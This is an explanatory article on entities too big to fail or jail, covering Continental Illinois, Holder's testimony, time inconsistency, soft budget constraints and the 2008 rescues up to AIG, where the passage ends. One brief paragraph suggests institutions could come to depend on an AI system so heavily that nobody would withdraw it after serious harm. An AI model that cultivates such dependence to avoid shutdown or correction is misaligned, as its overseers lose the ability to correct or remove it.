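# Too big to fail and too big to jail: entities that cannot credibly be punished

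## What makes an entity unpunishable

"Too big to fail" and "too big to jail" are popular names for a problem in law enforcement and economic policy. An authority has the power to impose a legal penalty on a company and knows the company deserves it, but does not act because the penalty would hurt too many people who were not involved. The company may be a bank that holds the reserves of hundreds of smaller banks, or a manufacturer whose conviction would put tens of thousands of people out of work.

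An *unpunishable entity* is one that the enforcer could lawfully sanction but will not, because the collateral harm is too great. The *enforcer* is whoever decides whether to carry out a sanction, usually a prosecutor, regulator, treasury or court, and sometimes a large customer. *Collateral harm* is the harm a sanction does to people other than the entity sanctioned. An entity may be unpunishable only by a particular sanction at a particular time. For example, a bank may be safe from closure even though its managers may still lose their jobs.

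### Other ways to escape a penalty

Most offenders who go unpunished do so for more ordinary reasons. The most common reason is probably that nobody finds out. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. From the end of 2001, Andersen's former clients, about a fifth of large listed American firms, had to find new auditors, while journalists and short sellers searched among them for the next scandal. Frauds that had begun before the collapse came to light more often at these firms than at firms with other auditors. Earlier research on Andersen's audits suggests that the two groups had been equally dishonest before the collapse. If so, the gap implies that ordinary scrutiny catches about one fraud in three. This is an upper bound, since the extra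 scrutiny will not have found every fraud.

An offender may also be unable to pay. Shavell (1986) modeled this case in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage can lose only $30,000, so liability for the full amount deters him no more than liability for $30,000 would. In Shavell's model, when injurers must pay for any harm they cause, those with very few assets take no care, and care rises with wealth. His corporate example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Such an offender has too little to lose, whereas an unpunishable entity may have plenty to lose, but punishing it could also seriously harm the people around it.

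Some officials take bribes or come to serve the industry they oversee. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in The New Rambler, quotes Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's definition of capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A prosecutor who spares a company because its innocent employees would lose their jobs may be mistaken, but she is trying to serve the public. The two cases are not always easy to distinguish. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, concedes that the public interest is hard to define and suggests looking for it in the statutes that Congress has passed. An enforcer who withholds a statutory penalty has departed from the statute, whatever the motive, and the company will usually have argued for that decision.

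Sometimes the law forbids the sanction. In August 2016 a US appeals court upheld the United Nations' immunity from a claim on behalf of 5,000 cholera victims who blamed the UN for the epidemic in Haiti (McFadden 2016, *US appeals court upholds UN immunity from Haiti cholera suit*). The governing treaty shields the UN from "every form of legal process" unless the UN expressly waives the protection, as quoted in a US government letter posted by Opinio Juris. According to Justia's summary of *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), the appeal depended mainly on the UN's separate treaty duty to provide a way of settling private claims. The harm a judgment might do to the UN's work elsewhere was not a factor.

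The obstacle to punishing these entities is the harm it would do to bystanders. That harm depends on whether the enforcer would let the firm fail, convict it, or cut it off from its customers or from a service it needs. Better auditing, compulsory insurance, honest officials and the repeal of an immunity would not remove this obstacle.

### Letting a firm fail

Failure works like a penalty, although no judge imposes it. Owners lose their investment, managers lose their jobs and lenders lose some of their money. A government rescue removes part of that loss. When a bank fails, the bystanders who can be hurt are its depositors, other banks that have placed money with it, and businesses that need its credit.

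The problem became famous with Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank that was the seventh largest in the United States. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, describes the case in *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*. Between 1976 and 1981 Continental nearly tripled its lending to companies, to more than $14 billion. It also bought $1 billion of loans from Penn Square, a small Oklahoma bank that lent recklessly to oil and gas ventures and failed in July 1982.

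Regulators saw the danger by then. Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, and C. T. Conover, the Comptroller of the Currency, whose office supervised Continental, pressed the bank's directors to change its management and lending policy. The directors refused. William Isaac, the FDIC's chairman, remembered them replying that "this will be the end of the bank and you will be to blame", and the regulators did not force the change.

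Continental Illinois suffered a run in May 1984. Insured deposits made up only about 15 percent of the bank's liabilities, according to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*, and much of the rest came from large investors who could withdraw electronically. The bank lost about 30 percent of its funding in ten days. On May 17 the FDIC promised to protect every depositor and general creditor, although the law insured deposits only up to $100,000. It also supplied $2 billion together with a group of commercial banks. A second package that summer gave the FDIC 80 percent of the bank's parent company. The rescue effectively ended an FDIC experiment that had imposed losses on large depositors at smaller failed banks in March and April. The agency had hoped to extend the experiment to banks of every size.

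The harm that closing Continental would have done is still disputed. Almost 2,300 banks had funds there. The FDIC counted 66 with more than their entire equity capital in Continental, and another 113 with between half and all of it. Staff of the House Banking Committee objected that this count ignored deposit insurance and whatever a liquidation would have recovered. Isaac answered that he had never predicted that all these banks would fail. He expected them to lose more than $1 billion in total and some to fail, with their money frozen during a long liquidation. Later studies of other banks' share prices found mixed and generally weak evidence that investors expected the trouble to spread.

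Officials had to decide before any of that research existed. According to R Street, a think tank, nobody in authority wants to risk a national crisis during their tenure. Fear of collateral harm can therefore protect a firm just as well when the harm would not occur.

At a congressional hearing that autumn, Conover admitted that regulators had no way to manage the failure of the largest banks, and many listeners took him to mean the top eleven. Stewart McKinney, a Republican congressman from Connecticut, responded, "We have a new kind of bank. It is called too big to fail." He was probably not the first to use the phrase, as Marketplace's *The history of too big to fail* (2023) points out, but Continental's rescue put it into common use. The outcome supports the FDIC's own historians, who think "too big to liquidate" would have been more accurate. Continental's shareholders lost nearly everything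 and its top managers and directors lost their posts, but its creditors escaped losses, at a cost to the FDIC of about $1.1 billion.

### Convicting it

A criminal charge can frighten off a company's customers and lenders, and employees who knew nothing of the crime may suffer for it. In a 2012 speech, *Assistant Attorney General Lanny A. Breuer Speaks at the New York City Bar Association*, the then head of the US Justice Department's Criminal Division described how prosecutors weigh these harms. Defense lawyers, chief executives and economists came to his conference room to warn that an indictment would make the company fail, put innocent people out of work or even shake global markets. Breuer found some of these presentations compelling, though by no means all. He said tens of thousands of jobs could be at stake at large multinationals.

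An obvious weakness is that much of the evidence about collateral harm comes from the party that wants to avoid the charge. Continental's directors had made a cruder version of the same argument to Volcker and Conover. An enforcer without its own estimate will struggle to tell a real danger from one that is merely well presented.

"Too big to jail" became a subject of national debate in March 2013, when a senator asked Attorney General Eric Holder about the Justice Department's settlement with the bank HSBC. Holder, who said he was speaking generally, testified that the size and interconnectedness of some institutions had made prosecution difficult, because a charge might damage the national or even the world economy (American Banker, *AG Holder confirms some banks too big to jail*). The week before, Comptroller of the Currency Thomas Curry had insisted that "too big to jail" did not exist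 (American Banker, *How Holder's surprising too big to jail admission changes debate*). In May, Holder told another committee that people had misconstrued him and said, "Banks are not too big to jail" (Breslow, 2013, *Eric Holder Backtracks Remarks on "Too Big To Jail"*). The phrase remained in use, and in 2016 the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee used it as the title of *Too Big to Jail* (2016).

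A week after Holder's retraction, Mythili Raman, the acting head of the Criminal Division, told a House panel that size makes no institution "immune from prosecution", as Insurance Journal (2013) reported. This was correct as a statement of law, but it did not address the concern raised by Holder's March testimony, that prosecutors with full power to bring a case might hesitate over the consequences. Holder's retraction did address it, because he promised that the department would bring any case it could prove. Whether a bank had reason to believe him depended on what the department would prefer to do when it had such a case.

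### Cutting it off

An enforcer can also punish a company without shutting it down, by denying it a license, a government contract, or a loan from the central bank. The collateral harm then falls first on the people who use the company's services. If the enforcer is a large customer, it suffers some of that harm directly.

After Penn Square failed, the Federal Reserve could in principle have forced Continental's directors to act by refusing to lend to the bank. Michael Bradfield, the Federal Reserve's general counsel, thought the consequences of such a refusal "too severe". A bank that cannot borrow from the central bank in an emergency may fail within a week, so this sanction is nearly equivalent to letting the bank fail. For other companies, the effect of a sanction depends largely on whether their customers can go elsewhere.

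### Why size is only a proxy

Whether an entity can credibly be punished depends less on its size than on its substitutability, meaning how quickly and cheaply others can take over what it provides. Both slogans refer to size because it is easy to see and often goes together with harm to bystanders. But a supermarket chain with 100,000 employees can close and leave most of its customers a short drive from a competitor. If a firm of two hundred people runs a country's only system for clearing card payments, closing it for even an afternoon would disrupt payments across the country.

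The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks* sets out a formula for scoring the damage a bank's failure would do, regardless of how likely the failure is. The formula gives 20 percent of the weight to each of five categories: size, cross-border business, links to other financial firms, complexity and substitutability. In each category, a bank's score is roughly its share of the total for a sample of large banks, in hundredths of a percent. The bank's overall score is the average of the five, and a score above 130 brings extra capital requirements. A bank with 3 percent of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size, but if it scored zero in the other categories, its overall score would be 60, less than half the threshold.

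The formula oddly limits how much substitutability can count, though, and the limit most reduces the scores of banks whose services are hardest to replace. In 2013 the committee decided to cap the category at 500 because it was raising the scores of banks dominant in payments, underwriting and custody (the safekeeping of securities) more than intended. With the cap, a bank that handled every payment and held every security in the world would gain only 100 points overall for being irreplaceable, too few to cross the threshold on that ground alone, although supervisors can add a bank to the list by judgment.

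Connections can make a small firm dangerous. When the FDIC closed Penn Square, a bank with $436 million in assets, it paid off only the insured depositors. The failure wrecked confidence in Continental, a bank nearly a hundred times as large, which had bought loans from Penn Square. Those loans would have been bad even if Penn Square had survived, but its failure exposed them.

The speed of a failure also matters, and none of the Basel categories measures it directly. Other banks could eventually have taken over the services that Continental provided to hundreds of smaller banks, mostly in the Midwest, but a run that drains 30 percent of a bank's funding in ten days doesn't leave enough time. Regulators searched for a merger partner for two months after the first rescue and found none.

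### Moral hazard and implicit guarantees

Suppose a student's parents tell her they will not pay for repairs to her car. But she drives her younger brother to school every morning, and the whole family knows the car has to run. So she expects her parents to pay anyway, and drives a little faster than she would if repairs came out of her own savings. Taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss is called *moral hazard*. The garage lets her run up a bill because it also expects her parents to pay. It is relying on an *implicit guarantee*, a rescue that creditors expect though no law or contract promises it.

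Deposit insurance explicitly guaranteed deposits up to $100,000. Until May 17, 1984, anyone with more than that in Continental could only hope for a rescue, and cannot have been sure of one, or there would have been no run. The rescue gave large depositors more reason to hope for another. Critics charged that the largest banks could now take more risk and borrow more cheaply than their competitors, and the FDIC's historians accept that the agency's handling of failures gave people a reason to move large deposits to larger banks.

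A government cannot easily withdraw an implicit guarantee to rescue a firm. Bernanke (2010), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told the commission investigating the 2008 financial crisis that promising no more bailouts would not be enough. "Few governments will accept devastating economic costs" when a rescue would cost less, he said in testimony reported by Courthouse News, and even if one administration held firm, investors would suspect that the next might not.

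The same problem may now be arising with artificial intelligence. An AI company might become so important to the economy that no government would let it fail or convict it. Institutions might also come to depend so heavily on an AI system that nobody would withdraw it, even after it had done serious harm.

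## Why the threat is not carried out: the Samaritan's dilemma and soft budget constraints

Bernanke doubted that any government could convince investors that there would be no more bailouts. Kydland and Prescott had explained the difficulty more than thirty years earlier, in a paper about flood defenses, patents, taxes and inflation.

### Time inconsistency

A policy is *time inconsistent* if it is best to announce in advance but no longer best to carry out later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with houses on a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built there, and nobody would if they were sure that the government would never build dams and levees. But once the houses are standing, protecting them is worth the money. People expect this, so they build on the flood plain, and army engineers then build the levees.

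Kydland and Prescott call a policy *consistent* if, in every period, the policymaker chooses what is best given what has already happened, assuming later choices will follow the same principle. But people decide where to live partly by predicting what the government will do later. In the two-period version of the model, the best plan therefore counts the effect of second-period policy on first-period behavior, multiplied by what that change in behavior is worth to society. The consistent policymaker leaves this effect out because, by the second period, the houses have either been built or not. The consistent policy is also the best plan only if the effect is zero, either because people paid no attention to future policy or because their earlier choices made no difference to society.

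The problem arises even when nobody is shortsighted or corrupt. Kydland and Prescott found it "hard to fault a policymaker acting consistently", since such a policymaker considers the whole future effect of each decision. But nothing makes later policymakers care about expectations that people formed earlier. The Nobel Prize committee, which honored the pair in 2004, said the problem affects many policy decisions.

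### The Samaritan's dilemma

In *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975, reprinted in the *Independent Review* in 2025), James Buchanan looked at the same problem from the side of someone who wants to help. A helper decides whether to give, and a recipient decides whether to work. The table shows what Buchanan called the active dilemma, with the four outcomes ranked for each person from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) and the helper's rank listed first.

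| | Recipient works | Recipient does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Helper gives nothing | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Helper gives | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |

If the recipient works, the helper gets 4 by giving and 2 by refusing. If he does not work, she gets 3 by giving and 1 by refusing. She therefore gives whether or not he works. The recipient can predict this, so he compares the 3 he would get by working with the 4 he would get by not working. He stops working, which leaves the helper with 3 instead of 4.

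She would do better by helping only if he works. He would then get 3 for working and 1 for not working, so he would work and she would get 4. But if he still refused to work, carrying out the threat would reduce her payoff from 3 to 1, so he has no reason to believe it. Buchanan called the willingness to accept that loss "strategic courage". ProMarket presents his essay as being about individual responsibility as well as the harmful effects of help.

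*Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* adds altruism to the original game and concludes that altruism alone does not produce the dilemma. The helper must also dislike helping someone who gives nothing back, which is why she prefers helping a recipient who works to helping an idle one. A helper without that preference would be content to give and would face no dilemma.

Governments do not usually want to bail out healthy banks, so Buchanan's "passive" version fits them better. In that version the helper would rather give nothing to a recipient who works, but she prefers helping an idle one to watching him suffer. He works if she can first commit to giving nothing, but if he can stop working before she decides, she helps him. Enforcers are in the second position, because a bank makes its loans years before a government has to decide on a rescue, and a company commits its crime before a prosecutor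 opens a case.

### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai found a similar pattern in socialist industry in the 1970s. Hungary's reformers had given the managers of state firms a stake in profits, but when firms kept losing money, the state covered their losses with subsidies, tax relief, easy credit and favorable official prices rather than let them fail. Kornai called this a *soft budget constraint*, the condition of an organization that expects someone else to cover its losses. In the survey *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (2003), Kornai, Eric Maskin and Gérard Roland emphasized the expectation. A rescue that nobody foresaw cannot have influenced the decisions that led to it, but it does damage if managers start to count on another.

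Most explanations of soft budgets had been political, citing, for example, governments' fear of unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a lender interested only in profit can also create them. In their model, an entrepreneur asks a bank for one unit of money. She knows whether her project is good or poor, but the bank doesn't. A good project finishes in one period and repays more than it cost. A poor one has returned nothing after the first period and needs a second unit to finish.

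Suppose a poor project returns 1.4 if the bank adds the second unit, and nothing otherwise. The project costs 2 in all and loses 0.6, so the bank would never have funded it knowingly. But by the time the bank discovers that the project is poor, it has already spent the first unit. If it stops, it loses 1. If it lends again, it spends 1 more, gets 1.4 back and loses only 0.6 overall. The bank refinances because doing so leaves it 0.4 better off than stopping.

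The entrepreneur can foresee this. Dewatripont and Maskin assume that she benefits personally from a finished project, through perks or a better reputation, and suffers if the bank closes it halfway. A believable threat of closure would keep her from applying, but without one she applies. The bank may still make money overall. If seven applicants in ten are good and each good project earns 0.5, the bank makes 0.35 per applicant on the good projects and loses 0.18 on the poor ones. It therefore keeps lending, and poor projects continue to be started.

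Dewatripont and Maskin also considered in a footnote whether the threat of jail could deter such entrepreneurs. They doubted that it could when the lender needs the entrepreneur to finish the project. The threat is not credible in that case, because carrying it out would deprive the lender of the entrepreneur's work.

A benevolent lender finds it even harder to refuse. Suppose finishing the project is worth 0.3 to the entrepreneur herself. A lender that cares about everyone's welfare adds this to the 1.4, so its gain from refinancing is 0.7 instead of 0.4. It would refinance even if the project returned only 0.8, when a profit-seeking bank would refuse. Governments have good reasons to care about employees and customers, but this concern makes their threats less believable.

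Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to divide the money between banks. Suppose the first bank has only one unit and must find a second bank to provide the rest. The second bank cannot see how closely the first has supervised the project, and it wants a share of the proceeds. The first bank then keeps less of what its supervision earns, so it supervises less, and the finished project is worth less. If the project's expected return falls from 1.4 to 0.9, nobody will refinance it, and entrepreneurs with poor projects do not seek funding. The first bank's threat not to refinance is credible because it lacks the money. A government can always print more money, so it cannot make its threat credible in this way.

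### When a threat is credible

A prosecutor or regulator who punishes a company today suffers the collateral harm today. What she gets in return is mostly better behavior from other companies later. She will carry out the threat only if that future deterrence is worth at least as much as the harm:

*C* ≤ *G* × *δ* / (1 − *δ*)

*C* is the collateral harm minus any immediate benefit of the punishment, such as stopping a dangerous business. *G* is the yearly gain from deterrence, starting next year, that she keeps only by punishing. The discount factor *δ* is the value today of one unit a year from now.

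Suppose that deterrence is worth $2 billion a year and the discount factor is 0.9. Next year's gain is then worth $1.8 billion today, the following year's is worth $1.62 billion, and the gains from all future years add up to 2 × 0.9/0.1, or $18 billion. A threat is therefore credible if carrying it out would cost bystanders $10 billion, but not if it would cost them $30 billion, and any company that can do this calculation knows that the larger threat isn't credible.

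The $18 billion figure is a high estimate of what the enforcer would lose by retreating, because it assumes that one retreat would destroy all deterrence and that deterrence would otherwise last forever. If a retreat destroyed only half of that deterrence, the loss would be $9 billion and even the $10 billion threat would fail. The threat would also fail if the person deciding expected to leave office in four years and gave no weight to what happened afterward, because four years of deterrence are worth only about $6.2 billion.

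Governments do keep some time-inconsistent promises, such as patents. Once someone has invented a drug, the public would gain from letting every manufacturer copy it. Kydland and Prescott thought few people would seriously recommend this, since inventors would expect the same treatment next time. Honoring one patent does little harm compared with the value of all the inventions that the patent system encourages. Punishing a giant bank, by contrast, would do enormous harm, and there are few similar firms to deter.

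Whether an enforcer carries out the threat depends on their estimate of *C*. If defense lawyers persuade a prosecutor that a conviction would cost bystanders $20 billion rather than $10 billion, they have made the threat empty, even though the actual cost has not changed.

An enforcer can always threaten a smaller punishment. A fine that would cost bystanders $1 billion easily passes the test, but it may deter nobody if the company gained more from the offense than it would lose to the fine.

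### Building a reputation

An enforcer can make its threats credible by punishing consistently. This works best when cases are frequent and fairly small, and when the enforcer expects to operate for a long time. A tax authority can build a reputation for prosecuting evasion because it handles thousands of cases a year and no single taxpayer matters much.

A reputation for toughness earned in small cases carries little weight in large ones. The FDIC experimented with imposing losses on large depositors, but stopped when Continental Illinois was about to fail. Depositors could have foreseen this. If closing a small bank costs $1 billion and deterrence is worth $18 billion, an ordinary enforcer will close it, and so will an exceptionally tough one. Depositors who see the closure therefore learn little about whether the enforcer would close a bank if doing so cost $30 billion.

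Reputation can also fail to make a threat credible if everyone knows which case will be the enforcer's last. She has no future deterrence to protect in that case, so she will back down. Everyone can predict this, so punishing in the second-to-last case would not deter anyone in the last, and she will back down there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier case, back to the first. Real enforcers rarely know which case will be their last, but a regulator who faces only one or two enormous firms in a career is close to that position.

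Switching between refusing and granting rescues is worse than doing either consistently. VoxEU's *Dumping Russia in 1998 and Lehman ten years later* treats a refusal to rescue as an investment in credibility, and argues that policymakers wasted that investment in both episodes by going back to bailouts. The public suffered the collateral harm of the refusal, and investors still learned to expect a rescue.

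*Optimal Regulation without Commitment* (Dovis and Kirpalani, 2019) gives more practical advice for when people don't know whether a regulator always keeps to the rules or decides case by case. If they doubt its resolve, the best rule is the strictest one that even a regulator deciding case by case would follow. This is milder than the rule that would be best if reputation played no part. A regulator that decides case by case would be tempted to break a harsher rule, and breaking it would reveal which kind it is. In the example above, the enforcer should announce only sanctions that cost up to $18 billion.

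A little firmness may be enough when the danger comes from self-fulfilling expectations. If every bank expects a rescue, they all take risks, and when they fail together the government has little choice but to rescue them. If no bank expects one, few fail and the government can let them go. Barthélemy and Mengus (2024), in *Time-consistent implementation in macroeconomic games*, prove that in a large class of one-shot models even a very small ability to commit lets a government rule out the expectations it does not want. They state the limits more fully in an earlier version of the paper. The government must be willing to go through with the outcome anyway, and the result may fail if information is imperfect, if there are fixed costs or if the game repeats. So a slight commitment can help a government choose the better of two credible outcomes, but it cannot make a threat credible when carrying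 it out would cost $30 billion and protect only $18 billion.

### Handing the decision to someone tougher

According to *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Dughera and Marciano, 2025), Buchanan's recommendations included an ethic of individual responsibility and institutions that keep the helper from being personally involved. The economist Kenneth Rogoff made a related proposal in 1985, to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does.

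Suppose a government lets an agency decide whether to impose the sanction that would cause $30 billion in collateral harm, and the agency's head counts such harm at half its real value. She will impose the sanction because she puts the harm at $15 billion, which is less than the $18 billion value of deterrence. If companies know this, they may behave well enough that she rarely has to impose it.

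The government still counts the full $30 billion, and would gain $12 billion by overruling her. The arrangement holds only if the delay, legal obstacles and embarrassment of overruling her would outweigh that gain. Embarrassment is minor compared with a banking crisis. A formally separate agency also may not be tough to begin with. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve made the main decisions about Continental, and their officials feared a collapse as much as any politician would have.

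Delegation has a drawback even when the government leaves the decision to the tough official. If a company offends anyway, she inflicts $30 billion of harm on the public to protect $18 billion of deterrence. The government wanted her threat to deter companies, but it may regret that she carries it out.

Dividing the power to rescue is a variation on Dewatripont and Maskin's two banks. A rescue is harder to arrange if three bodies must agree to pay for it and each has a limited budget. Dewatripont and Maskin mention a related idea from the finance literature, that renegotiation gets more difficult as more parties take part. In a real emergency, however, the three bodies may still agree.

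### Banning rescues by law

Kydland and Prescott wanted policymakers to follow rules simple enough that everyone would notice a breach. They suggested that Congress pass monetary and fiscal policy rules that would take effect only after two years, which would make improvising nearly impossible. They also proposed making rules difficult to change "in all but emergency situations". That exception is sensible for tax policy, but a ban on rescues that included it would have very little effect, since the collapse of a large bank is always an emergency.

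The European Union has tried a ban without an explicit exception. Article 125 of its main treaty says that neither the Union nor its member states may take on another member government's debts. Euro-area governments nevertheless lent Greece tens of billions of euros in 2010, when a default threatened banks across the continent. In *Pringle v Government of Ireland* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that the article allows loans if the borrowing state remains responsible for its own debts and accepts conditions that push it toward sound budgets. The ban did not prevent the rescue, though it affected the form the rescue took and probably made the terms harsher.

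A legal ban on rescues, like a tough agency, holds only if removing or evading it would harm the government more than the rescue would benefit it. A constitutional rule is harder to change than an ordinary law, but lawyers can often find a reading that permits what ministers urgently need.

Laws work better when they prevent the need for a rescue than when they forbid the rescue itself. In the flood-plain example, the useful law prohibits building the houses, because a law against levees would come under pressure once families lived there. *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (2013) applies this idea to companies. In its model, a government cannot resist buying up the debts of firms in distress, and the remedy is to limit how much a firm may borrow relative to its value, so that it avoids the kind of trouble that tempts the government to step in.

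Someone still has to enforce the limit while business is good and the firm is objecting. This is easier than letting the firm fail, but it doesn't always happen. Continental's regulators, for example, gave way to its directors.

### Keeping firms guessing

A government can also decline to say whom it would rescue. Central bankers call this constructive ambiguity. A bank that isn't sure of a rescue should be more careful, and its creditors should watch it more closely.

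A treasury's silence about whether it would close a failing bank creates doubt only if the decision could go either way. If closing the bank would cost $17 billion to $19 billion and deterrence is worth $18 billion, even a well-informed creditor cannot predict what the treasury will do. If closing it would cost $30 billion, the creditor can calculate as easily as the treasury that the bank will not be closed. Ambiguity therefore worries medium-sized banks most and the largest banks least, although the largest could do the most harm.

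Nosal and Ordoñez (2016), in *Uncertainty as commitment*, describe a more promising mechanism based on the government's own uncertainty. When the first bank gets into trouble, officials often cannot tell whether the problem is isolated, in which case a healthy competitor could take over the bank, or the start of a general crisis.

The two-bank model in the paper's 2013 working-paper version shows how this can discipline banks. Each bank has a project worth 4 when finished, and a project in trouble needs one more unit of cash. A unit of private cash costs society 1, while a unit of public money costs 3 because taxes do damage. There is a 30 percent chance that both banks will need cash, a 40 percent chance that exactly one will, and a 30 percent chance that neither will. When a particular bank gets into trouble, the chance that the other is also in trouble is 0.3/0.5, or 60 percent.

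The government can rescue at once or wait. If both banks are in trouble, an immediate rescue saves two projects at a net gain of 1 each, while waiting loses the first and saves the second. If only one is in trouble, waiting lets the healthy bank take over its project at a net gain of 3. An immediate rescue would instead produce a net loss of 1, because it gains 1 on the troubled bank but wastes 2 on the healthy bank, which also receives the cheap money in the model. The expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 from rescuing at once and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 from waiting, so the government waits and the first bank fails.

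Neither bank wants to run out of cash first, so each tries to hold slightly more than the other. They stop only when both hold enough to finish their own projects, and by then neither needs a rescue. The government has made no promise, and it would still rescue both banks if it knew that both were in trouble.

The mechanism has several weak points. With these numbers, the government stops waiting once it is more than 80 percent sure that the trouble is general, so good early information makes banks less careful. The mechanism also works only if officials cannot keep the first bank alive on small loans while they investigate. If banks insure one another against individual bad luck, the timing of a failure helps show whether the trouble is general. In a more realistic version, where chance also affects how much cash a bank has left, banks take less risk than they would if they were sure of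 a rescue, but more than is ideal.

Size is the most serious weakness. No competitor may be able to take over a very large bank, so the government has to rescue it even if it fails first. The large bank can then borrow freely, and smaller banks need only be slightly more careful than it is. Continental fits this account, because the FDIC rescued it despite being as uncertain as the model requires. Nosal and Ordoñez quote the FDIC's Isaac as saying that his staff had only "sparse numbers" on how many other banks were in danger.

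### When an expected rescue is worth having

A government's ability to commit to no rescues can leave society worse off, although the argument so far has assumed the opposite. A small change to the two-bank example is enough to produce this result.

If banks are certain that no rescue will come, each holds a spare unit of cash and both projects always finish. Each project is worth 4 and ties up 1, so society gets 6 in total. If banks expect a rescue whenever both are in trouble, they hold no spare cash. Society then gets 8 when neither needs help, 7 when one does and 2 when both do. The average is 5.8, so ruling out rescues is slightly better. If public money costs 2 instead of 3, the outcome when both banks need help rises from 2 to 4, and the average rises to 6.4. Society then does better when banks expect rescues, because they no longer set aside money they usually don't need.

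Nosal and Ordoñez discuss several economists who have defended bailouts along these lines. Edward Green and Todd Keister argued that rescues can be optimal because they stop banks from holding too much cash. Javier Bianchi found that rescues encourage much less risk-taking if governments offer them only in a general crisis. Dewatripont and Maskin made a similar case for soft budgets. A lender that cannot be persuaded to make a second loan also turns away slow projects that would have been very profitable, and in one version of their model everyone is better off with large banks that are willing to lend again.

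This defense is stronger for bailouts than for leniency toward crime. A bank can suffer in a crisis that it did little to cause, and insurance against bad luck is useful even though it makes people a bit careless. Fraud is a decision, and the public gains nothing when managers feel insured against being caught. Leniency does have one comparable benefit where the line between aggressive and illegal business is blurred, because a company that fears ruin for a single mistake may give up lawful activities that its customers value.

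## How rescue replaced bankruptcy in 2008

Between March and October 2008, American officials decided five times whether to let large financial firms fail. The only firm they refused to rescue was the investment bank Lehman Brothers, and two days later they rescued the insurer AIG.

The firms in trouble had made similar mistakes. They had put enormous sums into American mortgages and property, prices were falling, and nobody could say what these investments were worth. The investment banks also borrowed heavily through repos, loans that often lasted a single night. A repo borrower hands over securities worth a little more than the loan as *collateral* (a lending term unrelated to collateral harm). Bankers wrongly believed that lenders with this protection would keep lending even in a crisis. When lenders stopped, a firm that had to renew its repos every morning could run out of cash within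 a week.

When an ordinary bank failed, the FDIC took it over. Investment banks and insurance groups had no equivalent procedure until Congress created one in 2010, so in 2008 officials had to choose between rescuing them and letting them go bankrupt.

### Bear Stearns and the mortgage companies

Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five big Wall Street investment banks, lost its repo funding in March. Officials feared that its lenders would dump the securities they held and then stop lending to the other four. The Federal Reserve normally lends only to deposit-taking banks, but Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act let it lend to any company in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The company had to be unable to borrow elsewhere and offer security that satisfied the regional Reserve Bank making the loan. Nobody had precisely defined satisfactory security, but the Fed's general counsel later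 explained it as "You have to be pretty confident you will be repaid."

The Fed made an emergency loan on March 14, and two days later JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy Bear. To make the purchase possible, the Fed financed about $29 billion of mortgage assets that JPMorgan did not want. Bear's shareholders received $10 a share for stock that had traded above $170 early in 2007, while its creditors lost nothing. *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (Ball 2016), which summarizes the research behind Ball's 2018 book, points out that the Fed might have lost a substantial amount if markets had not recovered so strongly in 2009. The Fed also opened the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, which let the remaining investment banks borrow overnight.

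Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were shareholder-owned companies that Congress had created to support home lending. Together they bore the credit risk on more than $5 trillion of mortgages. By the summer investors doubted that they were solvent, and officials feared that mortgage lending would collapse if they failed. The Treasury had too little legal power to help, so Congress expanded its powers in July. On September 7 the government took control of both companies, and the Treasury promised to buy as much of their preferred stock as they needed to stay solvent, up to a limit that eventually reached $445 billion. According to *The financial crisis bailouts* (Lucas, 2019), common shareholders lost almost everything and the companies' bondholders benefited most. Foreign governments owned much of this debt. China alone held $454 billion of long-term bonds from American government-backed agencies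 in mid-2009.

### Lehman Brothers

After March, most officials expected Lehman to be the next firm in trouble, and they tried to estimate what its failure would do. In August, Patrick Parkinson, a Federal Reserve economist, wanted to know which firms were on the other side of Lehman's huge book of derivatives contracts. According to *September 2008*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, New York Fed officials were very reluctant to ask for the contracts because the request would send a "huge negative signal". They could not properly measure the harm to other firms without risking the run they feared.

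Rescues had also become unpopular. On September 9 the Treasury's chief of staff, Jim Wilkinson, wrote to a colleague, "I just can't stomach us bailing out lehman." By Friday, September 12, Lehman had almost no cash. Over the weekend the Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, and the president of the New York Fed, Timothy Geithner, nearly arranged to sell Lehman to the British bank Barclays. The deal fell through because British regulators insisted on a vote of Barclays' shareholders, which would have taken a month or two. On Sunday afternoon the New York Fed's general counsel, Thomas Baxter, told Lehman's executives that the firm had to file for bankruptcy. It filed at 1:45 on Monday morning. Its shareholders lost everything, and holders of its unsecured debt took heavy losses.

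Although the government refused to rescue Lehman, the Fed kept the firm's New York brokerage open with loans of $20 billion to $28 billion until Thursday, when Barclays bought most of the brokerage.

### AIG

AIG's insurance businesses were profitable, but one of its divisions had sold credit default swaps, contracts that promised to cover losses on mortgage securities. If AIG's credit rating fell, it had to hand cash to the buyers immediately. On September 12 it told the New York Fed that it needed $13 billion to $18 billion, and by September 16 the figure was $93 billion.

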